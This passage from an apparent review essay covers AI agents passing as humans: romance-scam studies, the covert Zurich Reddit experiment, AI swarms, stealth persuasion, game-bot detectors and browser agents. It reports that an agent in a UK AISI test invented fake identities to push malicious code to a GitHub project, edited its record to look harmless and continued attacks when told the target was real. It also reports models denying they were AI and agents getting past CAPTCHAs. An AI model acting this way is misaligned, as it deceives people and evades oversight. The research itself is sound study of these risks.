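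About 46% of participants (roughly ten people) installed the agent's app, and 18% (roughly four) installed the person's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but that depends on how many people installed both. If all four people who installed the person's app also installed the agent's, then six installed only the agent's and nobody installed only the person's. A split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four did not install the agent's app, the figure rises to about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

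The two requests also differed in appeal. Some people may have wanted a productivity app more than a puzzle game, or felt they were doing a favour for a friend who had worked on it.

Participants also sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages. Gressel and colleagues think participants trusted the agent more partly because it constantly tried to engage them and came across as a caring listener. It replied within minutes and tried to restart lapsed conversations. Real scammers, who text victims all day under threat of punishment, might be just as persistent.

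### Who suspected an AI

Some participants doubted at times that the agent was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Nearly all of them decided that it was human, and Greenberg reports that only one concluded without help that it was an AI. The agent once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself a second time, but participants accepted its excuses.

When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Guessing would have produced about 11 right answers, so the agent must have differed noticeably from the person. Participants had not put the clues together earlier because they had no reason to. The researchers attribute the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were, but that could explain only why people felt they should have known, not why they chose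 correctly. People who played Diplomacy against Cicero showed a similar contrast between those who knew an AI might be present and those who did not.

A warning might therefore help people recognise an agent, but recognising a deception does not always end the attachment. Linderman (2026), in *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway*, describes a woman who waited for a boyfriend she had never met or spoken to on the phone. Hours later he messaged that he could not get a plane ticket and asked her for money again. She doubted his story but stayed in the relationship. Nothing suggests that this scammer was an AI.

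### From an app to someone's savings

The misuse argument claims that people give an agent the trust they reserve for people, and that an agent can exploit this trust cheaply and many times over. The experiment bears on both claims. It partly supports the first, because participants trusted an agent they believed was a person, and some did what it asked. But no group chatted with the same agent knowing what it was, so the experiment cannot show how much of the trust depended on the false belief. The exit survey asked participants whether knowing would have changed their responses, but people often misjudge what they would have done.

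The evidence that an agent can exploit trust is weaker. Participants were asked only to install a free app, which took little effort and put no savings at risk. Both partners also introduced themselves as members of the study team, so the request had a university's backing, which a scammer's first message lacks. Most people can ignore such a message, whereas participants had agreed to chat every day.

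Participants also had to keep the study secret until it was over, so they could not freely ask a friend or relative for advice. Real victims sometimes can, although scammers often urge secrecy too. The experiment also did not test other protections. Banks may delay or question a large transfer, and some people consult an AI model. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That figure is based on the company's own data and measures how often people use ChatGPT for these purposes, not money saved or lost.

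The study did not measure costs either. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that gangs also make money from the workers, some of whom they hold for ransom.

Francis, Bright and Gallacher ran romance scams in a simulated online environment for *Cheap Date?* (December 2026). Very small models could not manage the scam on their own, and the leading models' safety features held up. Medium-sized open-weight models were capable enough and cost over 90% less than human labour. A simulation cannot show how often such an agent would succeed with real people.

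The finding about leading models may not apply to the friendly stage alone. Anthropic told Greenberg that its newer model, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that such tests probably include the request for money, which is much easier to recognise as a scam than weeks of small talk. When they told Claude Opus 5 to pose as a person and then simply asked whether it was a bot, it never said it was an AI. It did say so when they objected that using AI to deceive people was unethical, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still posed as a person after the same objection.

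### What criminals have done with conversational AI

In most documented cases, AI has helped human scammers with their work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an agent that handled the whole trust-building stage. The interviewees were not a random sample, but AI companies have seen much the same thing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a romance-baiting network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

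Outside observers may miss this kind of help, because a message that ChatGPT has translated or tidied up looks much like any other. Graphika's *Fauxmantic Overtures* says the firm, which investigates online deception, found little use of generative AI in romance scams in its 2025 report but has seen more since. The 2025 finding and the insiders' accounts could both be accurate.

Some criminals buy ready-made AI tools to help with scams. Anthropic (2025) found a bot on the messaging app Telegram marketed for romance scams. It used several companies' models, including Claude, to write replies for people to send. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, though not all of them necessarily defrauded anyone.

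The clearest case of partial automation is a network that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Date Bait", which aimed a fake dating service at men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the men. Human workers using ChatGPT then continued the conversation alongside automated replies, and a supposed mentor pressed the men for ever larger payments. OpenAI could see how the network used its models, and banned the accounts. It estimated that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but based this mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify. The network divided the work between chatbots and people much as one would expect from the experiment, but the receptionist chatbot did not have to keep up a relationship for weeks.

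A larger case appeared in September 2026, a network of fake dating apps that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes among the operations the company disrupted. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* gives the figures from Anthropic's investigation. A group based in China had built more than 20 apps and filled them with over 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. That is an average of up to 94 messages per person, enough for a real conversation. The case is the strongest evidence so far that criminals can run humanlike agents on a large scale, but the figures do not show how many users thought the personas were real or how much money they lost. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they are not typical of misuse.

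OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to help run romance and investment scams but still advertised for people to work as "chatters". The network's ChatGPT users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts. OpenAI took these as signs of forced labour, but it could not establish any individual's circumstances or confirm the scam victims' losses. If agents replaced such workers, fewer people might be trafficked into compounds. But Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that the gangs would be harder to find, because the compounds make them visible.

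Court cases can confirm losses that the AI companies cannot. *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, October 2026) reported that three people had admitted to a dating-app fraud with victims in 25 US states, Germany and Austria. They had used AI-driven video, which helps a person keep up a false identity but does not hold the conversation as an agent would. According to FBI figures reported by KSL, Americans lost nearly $1 billion to romance scams in 2025, 38% more than the year before. That total covers all romance scams, so it does not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

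## Covert AI accounts in online discussion

An account in a public discussion reaches everyone who reads the thread, whereas a romance scammer has to win one person's trust. Someone who controls several accounts can also make an opinion look more popular than it is. The best-known test of how well AI can influence such discussions was an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part.

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments, but from November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted comments written by language models. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 such comments. The researchers used 34 accounts, according to a 404 Media article that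 Administrata reposted. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* notes that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so the accounts were not fully autonomous.

Some comments drew on invented experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the false identities. Such a comment looks like first-hand testimony, which an openly AI account could not give. Vice reports that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies.

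Users of r/changemyview can award a "delta" to someone whose comment changes their mind, and the researchers measured persuasion by counting deltas. According to their draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and no user raised the concern that AI might have written them.

The moderators found out only when the researchers told them, as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Reddit's automated spam filters had already "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other people without telling the owner. This does not show that the filters recognised AI-written text, because spam filters can react to many things about a new account.

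The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in late April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They had helped more than a dozen academic teams with their research, and they considered an earlier OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum. The Zurich researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it, in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

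Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, although it had given the principal investigator a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). It then told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

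### What the Reddit results cannot show

Without a published paper, outsiders cannot check how the researchers reached their figure of three to six times. The figure depends heavily on which human comments they used for comparison. Many people on a forum write a quick remark with little hope of changing anyone's mind, so an AI that writes a full, tailored argument every time could beat the average comment without beating a person who was trying. The figure also depends on how the researchers treated comments hidden by spam filters, since a comment that nobody sees cannot earn a delta.

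A delta publicly marks a change of mind by someone who came to the forum asking for counterarguments. It does not show whether the change lasted or how the thread affected people who read it without replying. Even a high rate of deltas would not show that the deception worked unless there were a comparison group of openly AI accounts, and the forum's rules did not allow such accounts. If the accounts were as persuasive as the draft suggests, the false life stories may still have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

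The lack of complaints is also weak evidence that nobody noticed. Nobody asked the forum's users whether they suspected a machine, just as nobody asked the Diplomacy players who met Cicero. The forum's rules discourage members from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, so someone with doubts had a reason to keep quiet. Still, the moderators of a well-run forum did not discover the experiment in four months, which suggests few people there were sure enough to report it.

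### Groups of coordinated accounts

The Zurich accounts mostly tried to win individual arguments. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in 2026, warn about AI accounts that work together. They define a "malicious AI swarm" as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- They keep lasting identities and remember past interactions.
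- They pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
- They need little human supervision.
- They can operate on several platforms.

Operators of older bot networks wrote scripts, scheduled posts by hand and pushed the same text from many accounts, so investigators could find them by looking for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. In a swarm of AI agents, one account could post about football for months before making a political point about an election, while another made the same point in different slang and at a different time of day. If one version of a message drew more replies than another, the swarm could switch to that version within minutes.

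Operations that relied on people could vary their messages, but they were slow and expensive. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to influence American Twitter users in 2016. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Cheaper labour alone would not have brought those posts to more people.

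Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable if those others made up their own minds. If 21 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 83% of the time. If one operator writes all 21 opinions, the crowd is no more reliable than that operator. Readers who knew the accounts shared an operator would count them as one opinion, but readers who take them for separate people will trust them as if they had judged independently.

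Exposing a swarm of AI accounts might not undo the damage. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome exposure because it would make people doubt other accounts as well. They also suggest that people could discredit genuine users by calling them bots.

There is little evidence that anyone has run a full swarm. Schroeder and colleagues say they separate documented trends from projections, and most of their pathways to harm are projections. They mention election deepfakes from Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States in 2024, but deepfakes do not require coordinated agents. Their other main example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its apparent purpose is to get its claims into language models' training data, so it does not need to pass for a crowd of people.

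*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea of AI swarms to African countries, distinguishes them from botnets, coordinated false personas and campaigns in which people use AI to write posts. Its definition requires agents that adapt to feedback and act with some independence, so large numbers of AI-written political posts would not qualify. The Zurich experiment would not meet the *Science* definition of a swarm, because people reviewed the comments and the accounts stayed on one website. The network of fake dating apps that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 came closer in scale, but its operators had built the apps themselves, so their AI personas did not have to get past another company's filters or compete with real users' posts for attention.

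Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it.

### Does concealment bring influence?

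Studies of persuasion can help answer this question, but they often differ in what the AI hides. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that hid its purpose. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

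For the next eight weeks, the first group's assistant secretly argued against each participant's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. It could do so only when the subject came up naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The second and third groups used an ordinary assistant, but the third group also had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

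The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). A more sensitive three-question scale did show a small effect of the stealth treatment, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Everyone in the study knew the assistant was an AI and had agreed that they might encounter persuasive information, so the experiment doesn't directly test accounts that pose as people.

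It also doesn't show that hiding a purpose makes an argument weaker, because the two groups received very different amounts of persuasion. Four in ten participants in the stealth group never encountered the topic of basic income. When it did come up, the sentences about it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the stealth group had last heard an argument days or weeks before they were measured.

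Stealth persuasion was rare, and Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people it did reach only about a fifth as far as the open conversation did. People who were likely to raise suitable topics heard more than twice as many arguments as those who were not, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks may be a poor way to change minds. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and instructed it to present social media favourably, opinions moved about half as far as in the open conversation about basic income, and some of that change remained three weeks later.

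The assistant's main obstacle was having to wait for the right subject to come up. An account on r/changemyview would not have to wait, because it can choose a thread in which people are already arguing about the subject and write as much as it likes. The study is better evidence about a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions than about such accounts. That company might lose customers, because participants in the stealth group found the assistant slightly more biased than the second group did and were a little less willing to keep using it.

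Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than skilled people, even elite debaters. Participants gave their opinion on a British policy question before and after discussing it with either a person or an AI for about 14 minutes. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

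The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and did not ask them to guess. The AI could hardly have passed for a typist, since it answered in under a second with messages of almost 300 words. The researchers therefore also tested a version that wrote at about the debaters' speed and length:

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
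|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The slower, briefer AI was rated 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness across all the groups. In a live chat, an agent may therefore have to choose between seeming human and being as persuasive as possible.

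That choice should be easier in a forum, where long comments are normal and nobody can see how quickly someone typed them. Even the restricted AI matched some of the world's best debaters, and an operator could run many copies of it. But among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically about ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Other studies kept the messages the same and varied what people believed about the source. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' opinions, for instance on whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew that their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford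 Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that people were more open to opposing political views when they thought the message came from AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as written by AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were.

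So for ordinary arguments, posing as a person does not seem to make AI more persuasive, and may make it less so. But these experiments don't show what the Reddit accounts gained by lying. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Readers can check an argument about exercise, but they can't check whether an anonymous commenter was really assaulted or whether a crowd of commenters is real. No published experiment considered here measured how much influence either kind of lie adds.

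Operators may also conceal an AI for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. r/changemyview would have removed comments from an account that admitted to being an AI. Political campaigns might also fear a backlash. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most persuasion research ignores whether people see political outreach by AI as legitimate.

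### Fake accounts that nobody asked for

People chose to use deception in the Reddit experiment, but in July 2026 an AI agent made that choice itself during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, given them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they were capable of.

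One agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, looked for a way to solve the challenge outside the simulation. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. One of the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press for approval. According to The Record, it timed its fake endorsements to look like independent feedback. This was a small version of the false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

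A member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment to check. The maintainer later refused the code. When the suspicions became public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also protested, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

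The attempt failed because people examined the code. They did not need to know whether people ran the accounts, since malicious code is dangerous whoever submits it. Forum users rarely have anything as easy to test as code. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so as a by-product of pursuing its task. The argument about misuse assumes a malicious actor, but someone with an ordinary goal could also end up with an agent that invents supporters. However, AISI found unsanctioned behaviour in only 10 of 122 runs, and the settings it used differed from those of publicly available models. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its limits, though this does not explain every case.

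The agent may not have treated the maintainer as a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that the agent called the people it targeted "personas" and described them as part of the test, often for poor reasons. To see whether better information would have stopped it, they simulated the situation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. When they added 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

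Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm a real person when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly, but it went ahead with the attack when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models they tested showed the same inconsistency. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

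## Software that separates players from bots in games

A game server can record every move a player makes, so a company can look for agents without waiting for other players to notice them. To build a detector, researchers take behavioural traces whose source they already know and give them to a model, which estimates how likely it is that a person produced each one. Training then adjusts the model to reduce its error. A common measure of the error on one trace is

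*L* = −ln *q*,

where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If a person made the trace and the model gave that a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1. If the model gave it only 0.1, the error is about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Researchers then test the detector on traces it has not seen. These should come from different people and agents, or the detector could do well just by recognising particular players' habits.

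### Six detectors for a run across a map

Devlin and colleagues trained six detectors on 100 clips of human players and 198 clips of agents. The only labels used in training recorded whether a person or an agent had controlled the character. The researchers left out human judgments because they are expensive to collect.

Two of the detectors received the character's position on the map, two received the video, and one received a picture of the whole route seen from above. The last received a "bar code" of the video. To make it, the researchers averaged each column of a frame, which reduced the frame to a single line, and then stacked the lines into one image.

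For the test, the researchers used the clips that their human judges had watched, which came from other players and from other saved versions of the agents. There were 12 pairs of a person and an agent, and eight pairs of two agents. Each detector chose the more human clip from each pair. The researchers trained every detector five times and averaged the results:

| What the detector received | Chose the person over the agent | Agreed with most judges about two agents |
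|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85% | 47.5% |
| Positions, five in a row | 85% | 40% |
| Video, one frame at a time | 63% | 22.5% |
| Video, 20 frames in a row | 77% | 42.5% |
| Route seen from above | 58% | 52.5% |
| Bar code of the video | 72% | 47.5% |

The best detectors were correct on ten of the 12 pairs. That is better than guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%, so their true accuracy is very uncertain.

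The detector that read one position at a time could not have picked up jerky turns or changes of speed, because it never compared two positions. It can only have learned which places people and agents tend to pass through, so it would probably fail on a new map, and an agent might evade it by following the routes that people take.

The detectors that used video did worse, even though the video contained more information. Devlin and colleagues think these detectors overfitted, meaning they learned accidental details of the training clips. All six detectors could separate people from agents in the data used to develop them, so the weaker results appeared only with new players and new versions of the agents.

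None of the detectors could judge which of two agents seemed more human. They agreed with the majority of judges about half the time, as guessing would, or less. This is not surprising, since both agents had the same label in training, so nothing taught the detectors that one was more humanlike. Even when a pair included a person, a detector's confidence was only loosely related to how many judges had chosen that person. The best rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

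Developers could learn from an automated judge of this kind that their agent doesn't yet pass for a person, but not whether their latest changes have helped. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding an agent directly for fooling the detector, because it may learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses. For example, an agent trained to fool the position detector might copy human routes and still run into walls. The researchers suggest that a detector may need to interact with the agent, as Turing's interrogator did, to make finer distinctions.

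### A tactical war game

Świechowski and Ślęzak tried to detect bots in whole matches of a commercial game, *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*. Two players take turns commanding up to four soldiers each on a map seen from above. The soldiers can move freely within a certain range, shoot, throw grenades and use equipment such as shields and cloaks. A player wins by eliminating the other side or, on some maps, by holding certain areas or destroying certain objects.

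The bots were the game's own computer players. One part of the program scores the possible orders for each soldier, such as attacking or defending a place, and issues the highest-scoring ones. Another part simulates about 30,000 steps per turn to find a good way to carry them out. No part of this design is meant to make the bots pass for people.

The researchers had records of 93,195 matches. Bots played each other in 89,667 of them, a person played a bot in 2,190, and two people played each other in 1,338. People took part in fewer than 4% of the matches.

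The detector was a neural network with two parts. One processed six maps showing features such as obstacles and the position and health of each side's soldiers. The other processed ten numbers for each player, including damage dealt, grenades used and damage done to the player's own side. The network received up to 250 successive states of the game, so it could track how a match developed.

With so few people in the data, accuracy would be misleading, so the researchers used the F1 score instead. For either label it is

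F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *W* + *M*),

where *C* is the number of records that correctly received the label, *W* the number that wrongly received it, and *M* the number that should have received it but did not.

Suppose people made ten of 100 records and bots made 90. A detector labels ten records "human", eight correctly. For "human", *C* is 8, *W* is 2 and *M* is 2, so F1 is 16/20, or 0.80. For "bot", F1 is 176/180, or 0.98, and the average of the two scores is 0.89. A detector that labelled all 100 records "bot" would be 90% accurate, but its F1 for "human" would be zero and its average 0.47.

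Świechowski and Ślęzak's network reached an average F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method. The earlier method used only 20 summary figures for each match and learned from 800 matches, so the improvement may come as much from the extra data as from the new network. The maps contributed fairly little, since the network still scored 0.88 without them.

The network also performed worse on people than its average F1 of 0.92 suggests. It recognised 81% of the human records and mistook the rest for bots, a false positive rate of 19%. Its F1 works out at 0.84 for people and almost 1 for bots. The published figures imply that it mistook fewer than one bot in 200 for a person.

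These error rates would be a serious problem in an ordinary online game, where most players are people. If 990 people and ten bots each played one match, the network would catch the bots but also flag about 188 people. A company could combine several matches or require stronger evidence before labelling anyone a bot, though it might then miss more bots.

### Does a harder game make bots easier to detect?

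Świechowski and Ślęzak hypothesise in their abstract that the harder it is to create humanlike AI for a game, the easier it is to tell people from bots in it. Their conclusion states the reverse, apparently by mistake, since the rest of their argument supports the abstract's version.

The hypothesis comes from their list of 13 challenges in making humanlike agents. Many of these are things people do naturally but developers have to program, so any that are missing could help a detector identify a bot. Bots often react faster than any person could. People also waste time on things that don't help them win. In a game where a character left a trail of ice, for example, players might run around drawing shapes with it. Repeated mistakes exposed bots in the BotPrize contest, whereas people tend to learn from theirs.

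Emotion can also help distinguish players from bots. In *Tactical Troops*, a bot had two soldiers left against one enemy, but one was blocking the other's shot. The bot fired anyway, killed its own soldier and the enemy, and won. People rarely do this because they usually avoid harming their own side. The detector's input included damage to a player's own side, so it could have detected this.

Correcting one of these faults can create another. If developers take away a bot's perfect aim, it often plays too badly to be believable. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, a bot has little chance to show any of these faults.

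The reasoning is plausible, but the experiment hardly tests it, because one game with one kind of bot cannot show how detection varies with difficulty across games. Świechowski and Ślęzak mention that a detector for Pac-Man, a much simpler game, was right 74% of the time. That fits the hypothesis, but they warn against comparing detectors across games, because the results also depend on how developers made the bots.

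A proper test would need several games and a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the detector, such as how much work it takes to make an agent that human judges accept as humanlike. If researchers instead called a game difficult whenever its bots were easy to detect, the hypothesis would be true by definition. The test would also need a detector for each game, trained on similar amounts of data. The hypothesis would be wrong if detectors did no better in the games where humanlike agents took the most work to make.

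Werewolf might be a counterexample. MaKTO took a lot of work to train, yet experienced players recognised it only about half the time. But software trained on its games might recognise it more often, just as GPTZero did better than the questioners on chat transcripts.

The difficulty of a game can also change while its rules stay the same. A model trained on recordings of people may reproduce their idle moves and mistakes without anyone programming them. If that makes humanlike agents easier to build, then under the hypothesis they should become harder to detect, even in complex games.

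### Bots in games played for money

In online poker, players see little of each other beyond a username, a small picture and a series of bets. Good play can earn a lot of money, so people have a reason to build strong bots and hide them.

Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) describes a group of Russian students who became known as the Bot Farm Corporation. They built a poker program and let partners run it in return for a share of the winnings. Players on the affected sites complained that they kept losing "in robotic fashion", and the sites began using software to remove bots.

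The group responded by hiring programmers to make its bots behave more like people, with believable mouse movements, realistic chat and varying decision times, according to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*. Its partners also recruited hundreds of real people to open accounts and show identification if asked, so a site that checked only identity documents would have found a real person behind each account.

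At one point the group was making $10 million a year by selling access to its bots. It is less clear which signs exposed the bots. Kit Chellel, the Bloomberg reporter who investigated the group, says in *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024) that the big sites reveal little about how they keep bots out or how many there are. He says modern bots play better than the best professionals ever have, which may make them recognisable. But a long losing streak is only weak evidence that a player is facing a bot, since the player may be unlucky or facing a better human.

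Some sites publish figures for the accounts they catch. 888poker (2024) reported that it had blocked 161 accounts in 2023 and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 players, an average of about $89 each. The blocked accounts include those of people who took advice from software while they played, and the figures don't measure how many bots went undetected.

Poker companies also have mixed incentives. Chellel points out that sites make money from bot accounts too, and Bloomberg found that some private poker clubs invited bots in because customers leave if they find empty tables.

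Papaya Gaming, which runs games such as *Solitaire Cash*, filled its own tournaments with bots from 2019 until late 2023. Players paid to enter and competed for cash prizes. According to dwo.co.il's *Skillz v. Papaya*, a tournament advertised as having 20 participants could consist of one person and 19 bots. Papaya used some bots to make tournaments finish quickly and others to make sure that a particular player won or lost.

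Papaya's software assigned these bots scores and gave them usernames and profiles, according to *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (2026), a summary of the court's ruling. Between 2021 and 2024, the bots accounted for over 13 million participants, compared with about 11 million people. They were not AI agents, and Papaya could deceive players about who they were competing against without imitating human play.

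Some players became suspicious anyway. In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*, Judge Cote (2025) described evidence that Papaya had told customers more than 200 times that it did not use bots. It also changed the bots' profiles to make them look more human, and one employee wrote that the bots should win by smaller, "less obvious" margins.

In July 2026 the court ordered Papaya to pay its competitor Skillz $719 million, Papaya's estimated extra profit from the deception. Papaya told GamesBeat, in *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*, that it was pursuing all its options, including an appeal. By November it owed about $730 million, and a bankruptcy court had barred it from moving money out of its US accounts, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026).

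An expert for Skillz asked players whether they would stop playing if they learned that some opponents were bots, and 66.8% said they probably would. But 54.8% said the same about having to wait an hour for their results, so the survey does not show that two-thirds of players object strongly to bots.

Papaya held the records of play and already knew which participants were bots, so better detection software would not have protected its players. They saw only names and scores. Much of the proof came from Papaya's internal documents, which Skillz obtained by suing the company.

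## Software that separates people from AI agents on the web

Papaya knew which of its players were bots because it had made them, but website operators usually have to work out from a visitor's traffic and actions whether the visitor is a person. AI browsing agents have made this harder. These programs book flights, shop or post in forums on someone's behalf, using a web browser as a person would.

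A browsing agent combines a language model with automation software. The software sends the model the current page as a screenshot, code, or both. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a button or filling in a name, and the software performs it in the browser. This repeats with each updated page until the model outputs that the task is complete.

Older defences look for signs that these agents need not show. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay away from certain pages, but bots can ignore it. Other sites block programs that identify themselves as bots, connect from a data centre or cannot run the code in a web page. Browsing agents can run that code because they use real browsers, mostly ones closely related to Chrome. These browsers often identify themselves just as a person's browser does. An agent on its owner's computer uses the owner's internet connection,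 and some agents in data centres connect through home internet addresses. Signed identities can show who operates an agent, but only if the operator chooses to use them.

CAPTCHAs don't reliably stop browsing agents either. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on websites with nine different sets of defences. These included CAPTCHAs and free tools from the company Cloudflare (about 23% of websites used its services in May 2026). Two of the agents got through all nine when running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

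### Seven agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether a website could recognise browsing agents by what they do on the page. They chose five commercial agents (OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus) and two open-source ones (Browser Use and Skyvern). They built a website and gave each visitor a separate address on it, so they knew which visitor had produced each record.

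The three tasks were booking a flight, shopping, and reading and answering a forum thread. Each agent made about 1,000 visits. The human participants were 56 undergraduates, who did each task three times on their own computers. That would make 504 records, though the researchers count 546.

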